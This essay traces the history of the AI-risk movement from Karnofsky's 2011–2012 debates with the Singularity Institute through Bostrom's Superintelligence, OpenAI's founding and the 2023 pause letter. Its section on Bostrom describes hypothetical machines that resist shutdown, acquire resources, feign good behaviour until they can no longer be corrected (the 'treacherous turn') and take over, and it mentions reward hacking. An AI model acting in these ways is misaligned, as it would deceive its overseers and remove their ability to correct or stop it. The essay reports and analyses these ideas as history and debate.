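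Effective altruists compare causes by their importance (how much good it would do to solve the problem), neglectedness (how few people are working on it) and tractability (how much difference more work would make). AI risk did very well on importance if one accepted the argument that AI might kill everyone. It did well on neglectedness either way, since in 2011 Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn knew of only two to five groups working on safe AI. But it was far from clear that anyone could do useful work on the problem so early.

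Karnofsky pressed Tallinn on this in a phone call on 10 May 2011, and they published an edited transcript with the emails that followed (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn said the Singularity Institute had been the first to alert him to the problem. He put the probability of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared his position to having a terminal disease, when even a doubtful cure is worth looking for. Karnofsky thought working on AI safety so early was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

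Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later, was another sceptic on the call. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might not be a bomb, or that it might look so different from what the institute expected that trying to defuse it would set it off. He found the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they might not apply to whatever people eventually built.

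### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Karnofsky posted his objections on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. He argued that the institute's work, if it had any effect, would make a catastrophe more likely (Karnofsky, 2012).

He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument that its goals were friendly, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched it on. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error in the goals or in the machine's model of the world could be fatal, and nobody could have tested the theory first.

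Karnofsky thought people could avoid this danger by building a *tool* instead of an *agent*. Both work out which action would best achieve some goal. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to the user and stops. Google Maps finds the best route but doesn't drive the car, and a user who dislikes the route can ask for another. He believed that nearly all software could work this way, and complained that the institute had hardly discussed the possibility. A very capable tool could also help people work out how to build a safe agent.

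He also thought the institute's scenario was too specific, because it assumed a sudden jump to a machine that pursued one fixed goal. He saw a more than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

Karnofsky also objected that the institute claimed special insight into rationality but had few achievements to show for it, and that hardly any experts endorsed its arguments. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its budget and more than Thiel's 2006 gift. Karnofsky rejected the argument, made by some of the institute's supporters, that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation, and he noted that the institute's most prominent people rejected it too.

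But he called existential risk a relatively promising area for donors and suggested that they save their money for better organisations.

### The institute's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director since 2011, read a draft and agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially those about past competence, or ones that the institute had not answered clearly in writing. The institute had recently published its first strategic plan and begun to keep a proper database of donors.

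Muehlhauser disputed the point about tools. He argued that somebody will want an agent because agents are more powerful, and that even if the first six teams carefully build tools, the seventh may build an agent and destroy the world.

Yudkowsky replied that a tool could be dangerous too. Suppose a machine prints a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer. If no human can check it, people must either trust it or go without the cure. He borrowed another example from a LessWrong reader, in which a man asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The machine's answer is that he will soon die whatever he does, and he kills himself in despair. His death fulfils the prediction and eliminates the disease at no cost, although the machine did nothing except display an answer.

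He also pointed out that a lot of software already acts without human approval. Trading programs buy and sell shares in a fraction of a second, and they would be useless if a person had to approve each trade.

The first AI systems in wide public use mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky had expected. But companies soon began to let them act on their own, for the reason Muehlhauser had given.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

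Karnofsky kept talking to the institute, which was still tiny. In October 2013, when Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded a conversation about the institute's strategy, Yudkowsky's next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI, and he thought he might post the first draft on Facebook. Karnofsky did not yet share the institute's focus on existential risk. In a conversation recorded in January 2014, he said that people should be interested in global catastrophic risks and not in existential risks as such (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014).

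By early 2015 he considered the danger real. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and explained it at length in a companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 he had assumed that any really important topic would have experts. Computer scientists did not endorse the institute's arguments, so he inferred that they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to give. His best guess was that these had something to do with tools and agents.

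He began to doubt this inference after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing it.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* did the most to change Karnofsky's mind. He had skimmed it before it came out in 2014 and thought it made much the same case as the institute, but more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, the textbook author, agreed that getting machines to have the right values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None that he saw from AI researchers used his distinction between tools and agents, so he became less confident that the distinction mattered. A conference on AI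 risk in early 2015 convinced him that there were no unpublished counterarguments.

Karnofsky also had technical reasons. He came to think that *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it a reward, might make agents easier to build than tools. His idea of a safe tool had relied on people seeing how it reached its answers, but *deep learning*, which trains large artificial neural networks, produces systems whose reasoning is very hard to inspect. During 2015 he also changed his mind about how soon AI might transform the world.

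He had also wrongly associated some of the people with the argument from tiny probabilities. The leading staff at the institute and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford generally expected to show that the key scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

So Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because he found that experts had no good argument against the danger, rather than because he had found a new argument for it. This was a sensible reason to drop his earlier objection, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real. If AI researchers had never thought carefully about the question, he couldn't infer anything from their lack of counterarguments. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought more about the question than Bostrom and the institute's staff, so he relied heavily on the people who had warned of the danger.

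Karnofsky also lived among people who shared the worry. His housemate Nick Beckstead had worked at Bostrom's institute, and by 2016 ran Karnofsky's grants for growing the effective altruism community. Karnofsky thought his social circle had influenced him, but only in a "relatively minor" way. He may have been right, though people are poor judges of how much their friends influence them. His account is still more trustworthy than most stories of conversion, because the views he published in 2010, 2011 and 2012 match what he later said he had believed.

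### From thousands of dollars to millions

Karnofsky's change of mind mattered so much because he was by then running Open Philanthropy, an offshoot of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy advised the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on how to give away most of their multibillion-dollar fortune.

Tallinn had been giving for longer. He met Yudkowsky in 2009 after reading his essays, and by 2019 he had given Yudkowsky's institute more than $600,000. He also helped fund the Cambridge institute. The largest sums came later, mostly from Open Philanthropy.

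| Date | Source of the money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Thiel | Singularity Institute | $100,000 |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Research grants run by the Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Russell's centre for AI safety at Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Singularity Institute, under its new name | $2.1 million over two years |
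| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | The same institute | $7.7 million over two years |
| 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, as investors | Anthropic | $124 million |

The 2015 grant added to a larger gift from Elon Musk. Karnofsky had worried that the cause might no longer be neglected after so much new attention, and that he had seen the case for it at the same time as everyone else.

These donors' exact share of the field's funding is hard to determine because AI companies did not publish what they spent on safety. But Open Philanthropy was easily the largest donor to the field's charities and university groups by 2017, and nearly all its money came from one couple. The 2020 grant covered roughly half of the former Singularity Institute's annual spending. The grant to OpenAI came to $10 million a year, more than eighteen times the Singularity Institute's 2009 budget and about a third of OpenAI's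 2017 spending.

This money let people make a career of the subject. In 2009 someone who read LessWrong and became worried could do little more than write comments or send a donation. Ten years later such a person could ask 80,000 Hours for advice, apply for a grant to study the problem, and then look for a job at a charity, a university or an AI company.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The movement's money and contacts also helped start AI companies. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had commented on Yudkowsky's essays, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build a machine with general intelligence and had no product to sell, so few ordinary investors would have been interested. Legg and Hassabis spoke at that year's Singularity Summit and met Thiel at a party at his house. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, talked to him about chess,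 and Thiel invited him back to present the company.

Thiel's venture fund was an early investor in DeepMind, and Tallinn invested too. The company had raised several million dollars by 2012, and Google bought it in 2014. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. Still, a conference organised by people who feared superintelligence had helped one of the first serious attempts to build it get funding. DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere, but probably not so soon.

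Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, expecting to reduce risk mainly through its influence on the company rather than through what the money would buy. Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Few people were making these decisions, and Open Philanthropy was honest about the ties between them. When it announced the grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

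Amodei had changed his mind since the 2011 phone call. In 2016 he was the lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) credit the paper with turning the philosophers' concerns into a technical research agenda. One of its five problems is *reward hacking*, in which a machine finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Engineers could study such failures in existing systems, so the paper largely addressed Amodei's complaint that the institute's ideas were too vague.

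He left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and Daniela founded Anthropic with several former colleagues. Tallinn led its first round of investment, and Moskovitz took part. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud, invested far more. Anthropic's founders have since distanced themselves from the effective altruism label. But a new company that put so much emphasis on safety would have found it much harder to raise its first $124 million without people who already took AI risk seriously.

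### Whether money made the worry look more common

Critics argue that the donors made concern about AI look more widely shared than it was. If a few rich people pay for the institutes, conferences and fellowships, the number of researchers mostly reflects how much those few people care. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint, that work on existential risk takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming.

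They also measured how separate the two kinds of research are, using 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety and 2,959 as purely about ethics, and about 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. These figures are not evidence that safety research had crowded out ethics research, at least at these conferences. They also don't measure how many researchers feared extinction, because many people work on making AI reliable for ordinary reasons.

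The donors' defenders reply that the donors were persuaded before they gave money. This is clearly true of Tallinn, who sought out Yudkowsky after reading him, and of Karnofsky, who spent years arguing against the institute before he recommended any large grants. It is less clear for Thiel. In 2012 Karnofsky could find no public statement by Thiel endorsing the institute's specific views, and thought Thiel might be supporting it because he liked ambitious technology. Moskovitz and Tuna relied largely on the judgement of Karnofsky and his staff.

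The reply shows that most of the donors were sincere, but even a few sincere donors could pay for hundreds of jobs. Their money also made it harder to interpret the expert endorsements that Karnofsky had asked for in 2012. Russell had said publicly in 2014 that the problem was real, nearly two years before Open Philanthropy funded his centre, but researchers who took up the subject after that knew that funding was available.

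## Superintelligence, Hawking and Musk, 2014 to 2015

In mid-2014 fewer than five people were working full-time on alignment, according to *An Astounding Year* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. MIRI presumably counted only research of the kind it did itself, but the number was tiny on any count. A year later, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were all recommending the same book on the dangers of superintelligence, and many of the best-known AI researchers had signed a letter about making AI do what people want.

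### An article, an institute and a book

*Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a superintelligent computer, opened in April 2014. Stephen Hawking, two other physicists and the AI researcher Stuart Russell used its release to write a serious article about superintelligence. The Huffington Post published it on 19 April, and the Independent printed a version on 1 May. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014, *Stephen Hawking*). They compared the lack of preparation to replying "we'll leave the lights on" to aliens who had announced that they would arrive in a few decades. Almost nobody outside four non-profit institutes, they said, was doing serious research on the arrival of superhuman machines.

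The writers credited I. J. Good with the idea of machines that keep improving themselves, and they didn't claim a new argument. Not all of them had reached their view independently of the people already worried. A notice by Marie-France Moss (2014) for Cambridge's philosophy faculty names Hawking, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark as advisers to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of the four institutes. The writers added Hawking's fame and Russell's standing as the co-author of a textbook that most AI students had read.

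Another of the four, the Future of Life Institute, had not yet held its first event when the article appeared. Tegmark started it with Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014, while the institute's *Our history* gives May. The actor Alan Alda chaired its launch panel at MIT on 24 May. Tallinn had already helped found CSER, so the new institute was partly an American branch of the same effort.

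Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain that July, but its argument had been circulating among these people for years.

### How Bostrom's argument works

Bostrom first argued for what he called the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could be brilliant at everything and have making paper clips as its only final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky had assumed the opposite in 1998, when he trusted a superintelligence to discover what was right and do it.

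The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that anybody would build such a machine. To argue that somebody would, Bostrom relied on how hard it is to write down what people want. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. A simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be much easier to program than human happiness.

Bostrom next argued that machines with very different goals would use similar means, which he called *instrumental convergence*. Whatever its goal, a machine would usually achieve more of it by surviving, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. A machine that makes paper clips would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off and to take the materials they need to live, even without any hostility towards them.

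A machine that wants these things is dangerous only if it can get them. Bostrom described how fast it might gain the ability with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose a machine does all the work of improving itself, so the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, and it starts by gaining 10% a year. If recalcitrance stays constant, the gains compound into Good's explosion, and after fifty years the machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine gains the same amount every year and is only six times as intelligent after fifty years. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than in either case.

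Robin Hanson had earlier objected that people make the easiest improvements first. The equation shows that this disagreement is about recalcitrance, but doesn't settle it. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low around the human level, because a program might be missing only one insight, could read everything on the internet, and could spread to computers that already existed. He thought a take-off, once it began, would probably be explosive.

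Finally, he compared how long the take-off would last with how far ahead the leading project would be. In past races, such as the one for the atomic bomb, the leader was typically months or years ahead. If a machine went from human level to far beyond it in days, the leading project would finish its take-off before the next one began. The leader would then have a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough to take over the world. If the take-off lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time and could keep one another in check.

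Bostrom argued that testing might not expose a badly designed machine, because of what he called the *treacherous turn*. He predicted that a machine that is still weak and understands its situation will behave well to avoid being corrected or shut down, then stop behaving well once people can no longer do either. This idea is hard to test, because a machine could behave well either because it is safe or because it is waiting. Telling these apart would take other evidence, such as an examination of how the machine works inside.

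| Step | Earlier versions | What Bostrom added |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and goals can vary independently | David Hume on reason and desire; Bostrom's own comments of 1998 | A name and a defence, first in a 2012 paper |
| Most goals call for similar means | Steve Omohundro, 2008 | A more careful statement, also in 2012 |
| Intelligence may grow explosively | Good, 1959 and 1965; the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, 2008 | The equation, and reasons to expect low recalcitrance |
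| The first system may take over | D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, 1966; Vernor Vinge's race between two countries, 1998 | The comparison of take-off times with the leader's lead |
| Tests on a weak machine may mislead | Yudkowsky, 2008, on methods that work only while an AI is weak | The machine's motive for pretending |

Bostrom had published much of this before 2014, but most people hadn't read his papers. The book put the steps of the argument in order, considered many objections, and came from an Oxford professor and a university press.

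Some steps have more support than others. Many critics accept that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, but doubt that one machine would get far ahead of all the others. If none did, people might still lose control through competition, as Hans Moravec had expected, but they would have more time to notice and more machines to help them.

### Musk, Gates and the headlines

Musk was worried about AI before he read *Superintelligence*. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies to "keep an eye on what's going on" and not to make money, according to *Worries Musk*, a compilation from the Guardian. He mentioned the *Terminator* films and said there were "some scary outcomes".

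On the first weekend of August, Musk wrote on Twitter that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". People shared the message or marked it as a favourite thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. Newcomb (2014) reported in ABC News's *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* that the American edition was not due until 1 September. Many Americans therefore heard Musk's warning before they could buy the book.

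On 24 October an audience member at an MIT aerospace conference asked Musk about AI, and he answered that it was probably "our biggest existential threat" (Live Science's *Elon Musk*, 2014). He also compared developing it to summoning a demon, and many journalists put the comparison in their headlines, including Kedmey (2014) in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. In December, in answer to a question about the new software that helped him to speak, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could "spell the end of the human race".

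Bill Gates expressed a similar concern in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in January 2015. He expected machines to do a lot of useful work before they were superintelligent, and to become a concern a few decades later. He wrote that he agreed with Musk and didn't understand "why some people are not concerned".

These remarks made the subject harder to ignore, but none contained an argument that an AI researcher could check. They also associated the subject with demons and killer robots, which made some researchers less willing to engage with it. Bostrom's book became a *New York Times* bestseller during this period, but it is impossible to say how many copies sold because of Musk.

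### Eighty people in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers to a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The guests included academics and people from the leading companies and the institutes concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. The organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Tallinn helped pay for the conference.

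Participants began with law, jobs and the prospects for human-level AI. In the programme, the organisers asked them to save the question of what would happen after human-level AI, including a possible intelligence explosion, for a session late on the Sunday. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke at that session, and Vinge and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. Hanson and Anders Sandberg also attended the conference. The veterans of the 1998 debate on the Extropians' list were now discussing the same subject with people who ran AI laboratories.

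Nate Soares, MIRI's new director, had expected to spend the conference answering objections. He wrote in *An Astounding Year* that he found "a rapidly-formed consensus" instead, and he called the conference the turning point. The extent of that consensus is hard to check because the organisers kept journalists out and participants could not repeat what others had said without permission. The published accounts come mainly from people who were pleased with the result. People who did not take the subject seriously were also less likely to attend the conference in Puerto Rico.

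An open letter followed on 11 January. Russell, Tegmark and the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. More than 70 people had signed the letter when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it, and over 11,000 eventually did. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in deep learning.

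But the letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction, superintelligence or existential risk. The signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should study how to avoid "potential pitfalls". The longer document attached to it discussed machines that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks, but its only claim about their likelihood was that few people would confidently call the chance of building them negligible. People worried about self-driving cars and people who feared the end of the world could sign the letter equally easily. LeCun became one of the most prominent critics of the second group.

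Journalists paid more attention to the second group. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted one news report headlined *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. The field had agreed only that a milder version of Bostrom's question was respectable, but readers of the headline would have thought it had endorsed his views.

On 15 January the institute announced that Musk would give $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Musk said that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed (Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). Some people suspected him of trying to prevent a public backlash against AI, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. That motive is hard to reconcile with his remark about the demon.

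Nearly 300 teams applied for the money, and in July 37 of them received about $7 million in total, some of it from Open Philanthropy (Conn, in *2015*, 2015). Bostrom got $1.5 million for a centre to study strategy, and MIRI got $300,000. Most of the first round went to other people, which may have mattered more than the letter, because researchers could now get a competitive grant to work on AI safety without joining MIRI. In the autumn Bostrom also spoke about the subject at an event for British politicians and another at the United Nations.

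Soares still didn't know whether the interest in AI risk would last. Answering readers' questions that year, he imagined looking back in five years and either thinking "well that was a nice fad while it lasted" or finding billions of dollars flowing into the field.

### The researchers who disagreed

Rodney Brooks, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory and helped found the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, responded to the warnings in November 2014. He called it a mistake to worry that malevolent AI would be developed in the next few hundred years. He thought people saw real progress on one narrow problem, such as recognising pictures, and wrongly inferred progress towards a machine with intentions of its own.

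Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell later answered that people planning to move to Mars had better think about what they would breathe when they arrived. Ng's analogy makes sense if superhuman AI is centuries away or if nobody can do useful work in advance, and otherwise Russell's does.

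The philosopher John Searle, whose argument with Ray Kurzweil had started Bill Joy worrying in 1998, reviewed Bostrom's book in October 2014. He argued that computers have no beliefs or desires, so they can't want to kill anyone. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on computers wanting anything in Searle's sense, just as a chess program will take an opponent's queen without any desire to win.

Both sides could cite surveys from the time. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had questioned experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent put the chance of human-level AI at 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run effect would be an existential catastrophe. But only 170 of the 549 people asked had replied, and about two-thirds of those had attended conferences on general AI or the philosophy of AI. The 29 respondents from a list of the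 most cited AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 8% on average. Across the full group, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI, which is poor support for a fast take-off.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had signed the open letter, asked fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% said it was more than 25 years away and 25% said it would never arrive. Etzioni concluded that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A much larger survey that year of researchers who had published at two leading conferences found a median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.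 Its organisers got the same median when they asked again in 2022 and 2023.

Brooks and Ng have not changed their minds. In 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has scored publicly each January since. One was that no robot would seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. In 2023 Ng accused some large technology companies of encouraging fears of extinction so that governments would regulate their competitors. Hinton told the *New Yorker* in 2015 that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, but he publicly changed his mind in 2023.

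### Deep learning, Google and the comparison with 2008

The rival explanation for the attention to AI risk in 2014 is that AI had started to work. In autumn 2012 Hinton and two students entered a deep neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the next best entry. The following year Google hired all three and Facebook set up an AI laboratory. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, and newspapers reported that DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board as part of the deal.

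Musk had been an investor in DeepMind. The signatories of the open letter said they were acting then because of progress in AI, and listed successes in speech recognition, image classification and translation. Hawking and his colleagues also began with recent progress, but their examples were self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri. They did not mention deep learning, and Bostrom said little about it in *Superintelligence*.

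The worry about AI was older than deep learning, and the people closest to the technology were mostly calm, including Ng, who had helped to start Google's deep learning project, and LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Deep learning therefore can't have been the source of the worry, but its progress seems to have changed who was willing to listen.

Most of the argument of *Superintelligence* was already available in 2008, six years before the book, so comparing the two years helps to separate the causes. In 2008 Oxford University Press, which also published *Superintelligence*, published Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. That year Omohundro also published his paper on the means that most goals require, and Hanson and Yudkowsky held their debate.

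In 2008 and 2009 Horvitz and Selman chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, although some recommended more research on it. The *New York Times* covered the panel, but little happened afterwards. In 2015 Horvitz and Selman helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference and signed the letter, which mentions their panel as a precedent. They may have become more worried by then, or the letter's wording may have suited the views they already held.

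The public was probably already receptive to such warnings in 2008. Newspapers had widely covered a similar one from Joy in 2000, and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* was a bestseller in 2005. But in 2008 no large company was buying laboratories that aimed at general intelligence, so a researcher could reasonably leave the question to later generations.

People worried about AI were also much better organised by 2014. They had institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, a rich donor in Tallinn, and famous scientists on their advisory boards. Someone who became anxious after hearing about DeepMind could find a book to read and a conference to attend. Bostrom's book would probably have sold modestly to people who already knew his work if AI had not been advancing. Without the book and the institutes, people might have argued about jobs and weapons and heard about extinction only after the next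 breakthrough. That breakthrough came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players.

### The founding of OpenAI

Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic. In May he told Musk in an email that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

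They announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would share its research. Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students from 2012, became its research director. He had been in Puerto Rico that January. The backers, who included Peter Thiel, pledged $1 billion, but Musk himself contributed about $38 million (Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026).

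Founding OpenAI was an odd choice for admirers of Bostrom's book. He had warned that competing projects would be tempted to skimp on safety, and another well-funded laboratory would increase the competition. But he had also argued that whoever built superintelligence first might control the future, and a reader who believed that could easily conclude that the right people had to build it first. OpenAI's founders hoped that openness would distribute that power more widely. Bostrom later argued that sharing everything could shrink the leader's advantage over its competitors and leave it less time to be careful.

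OpenAI is the clearest result of *Superintelligence* and Google's purchase of DeepMind working together. Altman and Musk might have wanted a rival to Google even without the book, but they would have had no rival to fear if Google had not bought DeepMind. OpenAI soon did more to speed up AI than any of the institutes had done to slow it down.

Musk left the board in 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit business the next year, according to iTnews' *OpenAI defeats Elon Musk's lawsuit*. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the purpose of his donations. When the case came to trial in 2026, the judge made clear that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had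 abandoned its original purpose.

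## From ChatGPT to the calls for a slowdown, 2022 to 2026

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free. It was a modest advance on language models that OpenAI had been selling to programmers since 2020, so specialists already knew roughly what it could do. Most other people had never talked to a machine that gave sensible answers. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months.

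People who worried about AI had helped make it usable. A plain language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI corrected this with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns by trial and error to give answers that the second model scores highly. One of its inventors was Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who was advising Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, called the method a key technique that made ChatGPT possible. Research on getting AI to do what people want thus helped create a product that rivals rushed to copy.

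GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023 and surprised even people who had expected rapid progress. At an alignment workshop that February, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever had argued that researchers should take the prospect of human-level AI seriously. One participant, who still sensed some hesitation about the idea, recalled in the talk *AGI Safety* that GPT-4 came out no more than two weeks later and exceeded expectations.

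### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after GPT-4's release. The open letter asked every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute described a race to build "digital minds" that even their creators couldn't understand or reliably control. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the institute responded that this point had come.

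The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI charities, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. In the letter's notes, the staff cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and books by Russell and Max Tegmark. The letter's most alarming question was whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". That question could have come from the Extropians mailing list, though the letter does not contain the word "extinction".

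So GPT-4 prompted the letter, but the older community provided the organisers and most of the argument. Some of its members also explained the letter to the public. CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* lists interviews that several researchers at the Cambridge centre gave to the BBC and other outlets.

Critics looked closely at the institute's funding. The Musk Foundation was a major donor, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and Elon Musk signed the letter. Tegmark, the institute's president, said Musk had no role in drafting it and found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down a competitor. The suspicion was still reasonable, because within weeks journalists reported that Musk was backing a rival to ChatGPT.

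By then most of the institute's money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 he gave it cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* valued at $665.8 million. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes him as the largest donor by far, and says that he has no role in the institute's decisions and that it takes no money from companies trying to build human-level AI. Better evidence of its independence from him came in March 2026, when he publicly distanced himself from the institute and warned that its approach was "authoritarian", according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than eighty times the Singularity Institute's budget in 2009.

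Some of the researchers whose work the letter cited were angry about it. Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that the letter took a lot of questionable ideas as given, and that ignoring harms already happening was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut thought AI could contribute to existential risks, but through its present effects on decisions about issues such as climate change and nuclear war. She argued that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to make those risks worse. Tegmark replied that citing a paper for one sentence didn't imply that its authors endorsed the whole letter.

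No leading laboratory is known to have stopped training because of the letter. A year later, in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), one of the institute's founders credited the letter with starting a global debate about whether to pause.

### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, aged 75. He said he was leaving partly because of his age, partly to speak freely about the risks, and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). He had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but he no longer did (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*).

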